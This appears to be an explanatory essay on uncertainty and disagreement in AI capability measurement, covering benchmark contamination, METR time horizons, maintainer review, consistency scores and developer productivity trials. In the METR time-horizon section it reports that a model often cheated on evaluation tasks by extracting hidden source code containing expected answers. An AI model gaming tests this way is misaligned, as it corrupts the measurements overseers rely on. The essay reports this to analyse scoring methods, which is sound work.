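*Contamination*, which means that a model has seen the test's questions or answers during training, raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce some of the published solutions or descriptions in detail. This shows that the models had seen them, but not how many points that added to their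 scores. A contaminated model can also pass tests that reject correct solutions, so the two errors partly cancel and the score can look about right.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken (27.4%), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). They disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the agents judged to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. If all the other broken tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 77%, yet the best model had reached 80.3%. So models can pass some of the broken tasks, perhaps by guessing or remembering the unstated requirements, and subtracting the broken tasks would not give the right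 score.

### METR's revisions of its time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in units of human working time. It estimates how long each task in its suite takes a skilled person, $t$, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

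In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and replaced the software that runs them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of an early GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones. To separate the two changes, METR ran three models in all four combinations (horizons in minutes):

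| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks raised the horizon by 22 to 41 minutes, while the new software changed it by at most 16 minutes. METR attributes most of the revision to the tasks and to random noise. Some of the revision corrected errors, because METR had removed or rewritten tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. But METR also concedes that the new suite slightly changed the quantity being estimated.

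In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty that made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then tried other reasonable analyses, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time:

| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
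| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, oddly, improving the model's record shortens its horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

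Leaving out the published tasks is a check for contamination, and a 40% drop in the horizon looks suspicious. However, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Nearly all of the model's advantage over its predecessor on the published tasks came from a few optimisation problems, a type of work it also does well elsewhere. METR concludes that a handful of tasks can have a large effect on the horizon. This explanation seems plausible, though it relies partly on Anthropic's word.

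These alternatives all lower the estimate, but others raise it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks, which METR leaves out, lengthens horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the error cancels in comparisons between models, much as the shared reference bar's error did for the two laboratories.

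The scale also has unequal steps, much like the thermometers whose liquids expanded unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The largest disagreement came from a grading rule. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did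 not consider any of the three estimates robust. If the measurand is the ability to do the work, counting a stolen answer as a success is an error, but counting it as a failure may be one too, because the model might have solved the task without cheating had it tried.

METR's suite also had too few long tasks by then. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November it published another revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

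### An uncertainty budget for one score

Evaluators can draw up an uncertainty budget for a score, as physics laboratories do for a measurement. Suppose a system solves 60% of 500 programming problems, averaged over five attempts at each. The measurand here is the share of a larger pool of similar problems that the system would solve in one attempt, with a typical sensible prompt.

Suppose that the system always solves 35% of the problems, never solves 15%, and solves the other 50% half of the time. (In the third joint exercise, about half of the Intercode tasks had mixed results.) If $p_i$ is the chance of success on problem $i$, then with $n$ problems and $k$ attempts at each,

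$$u^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{mean}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nk} = \frac{0.115}{500} + \frac{0.125}{2500}.$$

The first term, from the choice of problems, gives 1.5 percentage points, and the second, from the randomness of the attempts, gives 0.7 points. More attempts shrink only the second term, which fits Seah and colleagues' finding that going from five attempts to ten reduced the uncertainty only slightly.

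For the grader, suppose that engineers recheck 100 passes and 100 failures chosen at random. They find that 4 of the passes are wrong and 20 of the failures are in fact correct. The corrected score is

$$0.60 \times 0.96 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.656,$$

so the grader had lowered it by 5.6 points. Because the engineers checked only 200 answers, the correction has an uncertainty of its own, about 2.0 points.

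For elicitation, suppose the score would vary between sensible prompts as much as Model E's did on Intercode. Model E scored 67.5, 62.0 and 62.8 with three different prompts. The standard deviation of these scores is 3.0 points, though three prompts give only a rough estimate.

| Source | Correction (points) | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problems | none | 1.5 |
| Repeated attempts | none | 0.7 |
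| Grader | +5.6 | 2.0 |
| Elicitation | none | 3.0 |
| Total | +5.6 | 4.0 |

The result is 65.6 ± 4.0%, compared with 60.0 ± 1.7% when only the problems and the attempts are considered. (Strictly, correcting for the grader shrinks those two terms by about a quarter, but this hardly affects the total.) The budget has no entry for contamination because nobody has a good way to convert evidence of exposure into points, so any contamination remains dark uncertainty.

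When two laboratories test the same system on the same problems with the same grader, the errors from the choice of problems and from the grader cancel in the difference between their scores. That difference has a standard uncertainty of about 4.4 points if their prompts differ, but 1.0 point if their prompts are identical. A gap of 5 points is therefore unremarkable with different prompts, but is 5 sigma with identical ones. In the second case, one laboratory almost certainly has a fault in its program, and the two should exchange logs, as the institutes did for GSM8K.

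### When a different prompt is an error

The institutes treated their two disagreements differently. Singapore replaced its GSM8K score, because a program that misreads or cuts off an answer is wrong under any sensible definition of mathematical ability. No institute replaced its SQuAD2.0 score. Nobody had specified how much help the model should get from its prompt, so all three scores could be correct, just as a steel rod has one length at 20 °C and another at 23 °C.

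The comparison with the rod is limited because evaluators have no law for converting a score from one prompt to another. On Intercode, the prompt with a worked example lowered Model F's score by 5.7 points and the reasoning prompt lowered it by only 0.9, while Model E lost about 5 points with either. An evaluator who wants to know how a model would do with another prompt generally has to run the test again.

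Whether weak elicitation is an error depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know what ordinary users will get can average over those users' prompts and include the spread between prompts in the uncertainty. A safety institute usually wants to know the most a model could do for a determined person. For that purpose, a poor prompt is a systematic error that always lowers the score, so the British 73.3 on SQuAD2.0 was at least 9 points too low. The American 82.7 may also be too low, since nobody showed that the prompt was the best possible, so a symmetrical ± would be misleading.

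The simplest way to make laboratories' results agree is to specify the model version, prompt, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. This reduces what JCGM calls definitional uncertainty, but the score then describes only that setup. If the institutes had agreed on a single prompt for SQuAD2.0, they would probably have got nearly the same score, but they would not have learned that the prompt could change it by 9 points.

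## When AI capability estimates differ because they measure different things

The institutes' three scores on SQuAD2.0 could all be correct if they measure different things. Evaluators often explain larger disagreements the same way, and sometimes they are right. But anyone can use this explanation to dismiss an embarrassing test result, and Tal's argument implies that the gap between two scores can never refute it on its own.

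The claim is worth accepting if it could have failed and did not. Four checks help, and AI evaluators can often make them more easily than physicists can:

- Somebody can define each quantity without mentioning the gap, and has a reason to want to know both.
- The gap remains when evaluators hold everything else fixed, ideally by scoring the same work in both ways. (Nobody can count the same neutrons in a bottle and in a beam.)
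- The claim predicts something besides the gap, such as its size or which models it affects most.
- Each method gives much the same answer when other people repeat it, as Regnault required of thermometers.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program's code. The project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it into the program. Automated tests check whether the changed code works, but maintainers also want documentation, new tests and readable code.

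In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of 19 points either way. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. The table shows how many had each kind of problem:

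| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The 25% in the first row is one of the four passing submissions, whose code passed the tests without working properly. The tests were supposed to catch that, so it counts as an error in the tests. The problems in the other rows lie outside what the tests were meant to measure, and they were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, as we would expect if correctness and readiness to merge are separate quantities. But four submissions are a very small sample. Even if half of all passing code were ready to merge, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of the four was.

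In a larger follow-up in 2026, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers weren't told which changes were which, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

On average, the models' code passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and the maintainers would have merged it on about 23%. Dividing by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness raises the second figure to 33%. That leaves a gap of 24 points, with a standard uncertainty of 2.7 points. Including the uncertainty in the 0.68, which rests on only 47 changes, raises this to about 4.3 points, and the gap is still more than 5 sigma.

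The maintainers rejected AI code more often than human code, so strict reviewing alone does not explain the 24-point gap. Part of the gap is test error, because some of the rejected code did not work. But the maintainers rejected other submissions for poor quality or for breaking existing code. Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found, but that lowers the automated score, so it can't explain why maintainers accept less code than the tests pass.

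Part of the gap may come from elicitation. The agents had one attempt, while the human changes were final versions that had already been through review. METR estimated in 2025 that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the passing submissions mergeable, so an agent that received a maintainer's comments might make many of those fixes itself. Testing whether code is acceptable at first submission is also different from testing whether it is acceptable after revision.

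The follow-up was weakest on repeatability. The gap was 18 points for one project, 23 for another and 43 for the third, and only one or two maintainers from each project took part. The two who shared a project split the submissions between them, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed about the same code. The 43-point gap may reflect that project's high standards or just a strict reviewer.

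### Pull requests and releases

In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that AI tools raised releases, the numbered versions that go out to users, by only 30%.

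The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the 30% is an estimated effect of AI, while the doubling is a before-and-after comparison that includes everything else that changed at the company in those months. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for company-wide changes in each month, their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They treat their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company they chose gave its developers unlimited AI tools.

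Demirer and colleagues provide a better comparison because they measured both pull requests and releases with one design. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Pull requests rose by about 150% and releases by 30%. The 150% includes autonomous agents, which can open pull requests but can't publish releases. Without those agents, the increase in pull requests is about 77%. For interactive agents alone, pull requests rose by 65.5 ± 2.3% and releases by 20.3 ± 2.6%. If the errors are independent, these two increases differ by 13 sigma.

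Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release the code, and AI does little to speed up those stages. They express this as a formula. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$ and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

$$A' = \left(0.75\,A^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Demirer and colleagues chose the two constants in the formula to fit the data on autocomplete, an early tool that suggests code as the developer types. The table compares the measured increases with those the formula gives, starting from the measured increase in lines of code:

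| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Formula | Interactive agents, measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | | 741% | |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Saved changes (commits) | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

The formula fits autocomplete well, which is unsurprising because it has two adjustable constants and only five numbers to match. For interactive agents, its predictions are too low at every stage. Demirer and colleagues reply that these agents also help directly with later stages. That is plausible, and their model allowed for it, but it means nobody can yet use the formula to convert pull requests into releases the way metrologists convert a rod's length from 23 °C to 20 °C.

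Separate evidence points to a bottleneck at the company. The load on each reviewer doubled, and humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%. He and colleagues could not measure how much the added code was worth.

The gap could still come partly from the samples. Because Demirer and colleagues expressed each increase relative to a developer's earlier output, they had to leave out anyone who had released nothing before. Among adopters of one tool, Claude Code, the estimate for pull requests included 8,242 developers and the one for releases only 2,800. If those 2,800 increased their pull requests by about as much as their releases, the gap would come from who was counted. Releases may also have grown larger, in which case counting them understates what developers ship. And the effect on releases built up gradually over the 30 weeks of data, so it may still have been rising when the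 data ended.

The stage after shipping is use. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in their total use. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that most of the extra apps seem to have few users or none. A manager deciding how many reviewers to hire needs the figure for pull requests, while an economist estimating what consumers gain needs data on use.

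### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with four versions of one task. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to answer every version in a family correctly on repeated tries.

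Both scores describe the same models and questions, so no difference in prompts, samples or graders can explain the gap. If $p_i$ is the chance that a model answers question $i$ correctly, then

$$\text{single-try score} = \text{mean}(p_i), \qquad \text{score for } k \text{ correct tries in a row} = \text{mean}(p_i^k).$$

The second score depends on how a model's failures are spread across questions. Four tries at each of four versions of a question make sixteen answers. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, all sixteen would be right only 61% of the time. The actual average is 86%, so the failures must be concentrated on certain questions.

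Another benchmark shows that the single-try score is not enough to predict the stricter one. *EarthRecord* (2026) put 226 questions about satellite images to twelve models, three times each. From its counts of right answers we can calculate three scores for each model:

| Model | Average of single tries | Right all three times | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
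| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 68.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 78.2% | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 18.6% | 62.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 31.1% | 19.5% | 42.9% |

GPT-6 Luna leads Qwen 3.7 Flash by 9 points on single tries and by 20 points when only one of several tries has to succeed, but it has no lead when every try has to succeed. These differences can't be removed by rescaling the columns. The last column is relevant to someone who can check each answer and try again, and the middle column to someone automating a process without checks.

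The stricter score is also much more sensitive to grading errors. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in 200, at random. The single-try score falls by half a point, but a family with sixteen correct answers fails about 8% of the time, which would account for most of the drop from 97% to 86%. An evaluator therefore has to check the rejected answers by hand before claiming that consistency is a separate quantity. Most of the failures here are probably real, because 73% of the wrong answers were on questions of visual perception. Random grading errors would be spread fairly evenly over the topics.

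The 86% does not measure reliability on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Models in everyday use may be more consistent on simple questions that nobody selected for difficulty. Later questions may be selected in the same way, since *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for finding further tasks that the best models fail.

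### Faster progress and failed inventions

In the autumn of 2026, two findings about AI's ability to speed up AI research seemed to conflict. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two models had largely failed to match a training method that humans had recently invented and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2%.

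METR's figure comes mainly from an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

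We can't calculate a disagreement in sigma between the METR and Epoch AI results because they measure different things. METR estimated how fast a company's models improve when its people, computers and AI systems work together. Epoch AI measured how well a model does one piece of open-ended research by itself. The two results conflict only if we add an assumption, for example that AI cannot speed up research much unless it can invent new methods. That assumption may be wrong, as may the theory used to compare the two values of the Hubble constant.

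This one probably is. Suppose that AI makes a share $p$ of the research work $k$ times faster and does nothing for the rest. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

If inventing methods takes up no more than half of research time, AI could double the speed of research by making programming and running experiments almost instantaneous. So a doubling at Anthropic is compatible with a score of 2% on Epoch AI's task. But if most of Anthropic's recent gains came from training methods that its models had devised by themselves, either METR's estimate or Epoch AI's test would be misleading, unless the models inside Anthropic were much better than Claude Fable 5.

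Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of it concerned tasks with clear answers, so it may be of little use for judging more complex work.

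Each estimate may also be wrong about the quantity it measures. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations that METR considers: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would be an error in the comparison, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch AI's percentages come from two models and one invention, so a different invention might have given very different results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results don't measure the ability to invent it.

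Some decisions depend on only one of the two quantities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the threshold concerns the pace of progress, a model's failure to invent a training method is only weak evidence that the models had not crossed it.

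### Pretraining loss and broader capability

Companies first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called *pretraining*. *Loss* measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen, and *perplexity* is the same information on another scale. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $N$ pieces, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

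A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain on average as someone choosing between four equally likely continuations.

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of its models' loss on the company's own code. Soon afterwards its leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested using perplexity to measure this. Perplexity is attractive because it needs no grader, nobody has to decide what counts as a good answer, and the scores don't bunch up near 100% as models improve. In December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which models learn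 from the results of their attempts at tasks.

From OpenAI's data, METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The benchmark index at Anthropic was rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. These figures come from different companies and periods, but they could differ even if they came from a single company. Similarly, which of two temperature rises measures as larger can depend on whether the thermometer contains mercury or alcohol. If a given fall in loss now raises the benchmark index by less than it used to, loss can fall seven times faster while the index rises only about twice as fast.

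A difference of that sort would not make loss and capability separate quantities. Evaluators could test whether they are separate by measuring many companies' models on the same unseen text and the same broad set of tasks. If all the models fell on one curve, loss and capability would be two scales for one quantity, and Kaplan's first objection would fail. If models with equal loss differed in capability by much more than the measurement error, the objection would be right.

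Reinforcement learning is already a case of this kind. It comes after pretraining and can greatly improve a model's ability to solve problems, but the recorded loss stays the same because it describes the model before that stage. A limit on loss would not restrict these improvements, which is also why Kaplan expects such a limit to shift companies' effort towards them. The limit would then change the relationship between loss and capability, however stable it had been before.

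Gaming is a different problem, because it makes loss a bad measure even of prediction. A company that trained its model on text very similar to the test would lower the loss without improving the model much in general. Some differences come only from units, like the 1% difference between the two rulers. Suppose two models give the same probability to a whole file, but one divides it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 500. If the first has a perplexity of 2, the second has a perplexity of 4. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters in the file removes the difference.

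### When the claim protects a bad test

The ranking program that marked LLaMA 65B down on MMLU was, strictly speaking, measuring a different quantity, but nobody had wanted to measure knowledge mixed with a penalty for long answers. When someone defines a quantity only after the results disagree, and no user would have asked for it, the difference is usually a measurement error.

People can also switch between two measurands as it suits them. Suppose a company advertises a score of 80% on a coding benchmark as proof that its model can do most of a programmer's work. When maintainers reject half of the model's code, the company answers that the benchmark only measures whether code passes tests. That may be correct, but then the advertised claim needs other evidence. If the company keeps using the score to support that claim, it is still treating the benchmark as a measure of programmers' work,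 and the rejections count as errors in that measurement.

Taken far enough, the defence would treat every combination of prompt, grader and task as measuring a different quantity, just as Bridgman's operationalism treated each way of measuring length as defining a different concept of length. No score could then be wrong, but nobody could use a score to predict how a model would behave outside the test. Evaluators who split a quantity in two still have to find out how the two are related. When the quantity is consistency, they can use the answers they already have. When it is maintainers' judgements, they need several maintainers to review the same code to separate differences between projects from differences between reviewers.

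## Deciding a live case, and the limits of the comparison with physics

In mid-2025 the best AI models solved 70 to 75% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Experienced programmers in a METR trial expected AI tools to shorten their work by 24%, but their work took 19% longer with them. Either someone made a mistake or these figures described different things.

The physics cases suggest six checks for deciding, in roughly this order:

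1. Specify both measurands. For the neutron lifetime, bottle experiments count the neutrons that survive, while beam experiments count decays.
2. Vary details of each method that shouldn't matter, as Regnault did with the glass of his thermometers.
3. Exchange one component at a time. The J-PARC group kept the neutron beam but counted electrons instead of protons.
4. Repeat the measurement with the answer hidden, as NIST did for the gravitational constant.
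5. Remove each method in turn, as astronomers did with the Hubble distance ladder.
6. Test the theory that links the results on something other than the disagreement. Physicists tested quantum electrodynamics by predicting the Lamb shift of ordinary hydrogen from the muonic radius of the proton.

The first check is needed to interpret the others. The theory comes last because blaming it is convincing only after people have looked hard for ordinary errors.

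### The trial of 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers, who were paid $150 an hour. They had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

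The analysis fits the equation

$$\ln T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \ln F + \varepsilon,$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining scatter. Including $F$ allows for some tasks being harder than others. The change in time due to AI is $e^\beta - 1$.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
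|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

On the logarithmic scale, the measured change has a standard uncertainty of about 0.08. If we treat the forecasts as exact, it is 5.6 sigma from what the developers expected but only 2.2 sigma from no change. METR (2025) also considers the evidence for the gap in expectations stronger than the evidence for the slowdown.

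Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have overused it, and they already knew their code very well. The projects were large and complex, the AI tools lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of them, and the tools' output was unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions. The evidence on ten other explanations was unclear. For example, some developers may have traded speed for ease, since 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. The evidence was against the remaining six, which included cheating, an unfamiliar editor and outdated models. The team warns that it had too little data to be confident about any single explanation.

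### What the checks show

Specifying the measurands splits the case into two disagreements. A benchmark score is the share of tasks that a model completes by itself, while the trial measured how long people took with and without AI, so both can be right. But when the developers estimated afterwards that AI had saved them 20%, they were judging the same quantity that the trial measured, on the same tasks, so one of those two figures must be wrong.

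Even "how much AI speeds people up" has several meanings. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests, with each document or pull request taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. If the engineer still splits the day evenly, they produce four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours before, a gain of 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, that output is worth 41% more. The trial's figure is closest to the first of these gains, because the developers chose their tasks before the coin flip.

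The second check, varying the details, has favoured the trial. Timing tasks from screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, against 24% from the developers' own reports on the same tasks. Extreme assumptions about tasks that nobody had reviewed yet gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%. Leaving out developers who did not finish some of their tasks gave between 21% and 42%. Results for smaller subgroups were much less stable. The only developer then known to have more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication a second developer reported over 100 hours, and including that person reduced the speed-up to roughly zero.

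The result also depends on the choice of average. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, supports both "19% slower" and "24% more hours". The first figure compares typical tasks, and the second compares total time, which long overruns affect more. The two figures differ because times varied more when AI was allowed.

These variations all reuse the same 246 tasks. To meet Regnault's standard, other people would have to run the trial and get about the same answer. Nobody has done that with the same kind of developers and tools. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people worked 56% and 21% faster with AI, but those used artificial tasks.

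The third check, exchanging components, explains much of the gap between benchmarks and the trial. METR's study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pull requests used 18 tasks from the trial itself, so we can go from one method to the other in steps:

| Who did the work | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | METR's benchmark tasks of about an hour | About 50% pass automatic scoring |
| Model alone | 18 tasks from the trial, averaging 1.3 hours | 38% pass automatic tests |
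| Model alone | 15 of those submissions | None ready to merge |
| Developers with AI | 246 tasks in the trial | 19% more time |

Changing the tasks made little difference but changing the scoring made a large one, which supports the view that benchmarks and the trial measure different things. But it doesn't explain why AI made people slower. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one of the 15 submissions, against 78 minutes for the original programmer to do the task from scratch, so a developer who started from the model's draft should have saved time. To end up 19% slower, the developer would have had to spend another 51 minutes prompting, waiting and reading. In the trial's recordings, developers with AI spent only 4% of their time waiting for it and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output.

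The last step in the table changes several things at once, because the developers chose when to use AI and often discarded what it wrote. In an intermediate experiment, researchers could give developers finished AI code and time the repairs, but nobody seems to have done this on these tasks.

No one has run the fourth check. Developers can't be kept from knowing whether they are using AI, but the analysts could work without knowing which group was which until they had settled the analysis. The developers' expectations probably didn't create the slowdown, because they expected AI to make them faster and reported their own times. Taking part may still have affected them, since several said the experiment led them to overuse AI.

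The case is weakest on the fifth check. Without this trial, none of the evidence in the dispute points to a slowdown, whereas the Hubble tension remains when any one method is removed. Because the trial had only 16 developers, *Counting the Bandages* also used a *jackknife*, which repeats a calculation with a different part of the data left out each time. The resulting interval runs from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes zero.

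The sixth check tests the assumption that a model which completes more tasks saves people more time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. So the assumption is at best incomplete for firms. Review was probably a minor cause of the slowdown in METR's trial, because fixing code after review took only about 5 minutes longer with AI, or 4% of a two-hour task. A direct test would vary the model and measure whether the time saved rises with its benchmark score.

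In early 2025, the benchmarks and the trial measured different quantities, which explains most of the gap between their results. The developers' belief that AI had saved them 20% of their time was most likely an error, because their reported times matched the recordings well. It is less certain that AI slowed them down.

### The follow-up and the tasks that went missing

The 19% figure is out of date because it describes tools from the first half of 2025. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (95% interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). The returning developers' result differs from the first trial's 19% slowdown by a little over 2 sigma if the errors are independent.

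But METR considers the new data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

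Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the rest. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, or by 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, AI cuts the total for the seven tasks left in the trial from 14 hours to 13, or by 7%. Randomising those seven tasks doesn't correct the estimate, because the trial has no data on the three that were withheld.

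This kind of selection had already begun in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The trial's paper treats biased recruitment as an open question.

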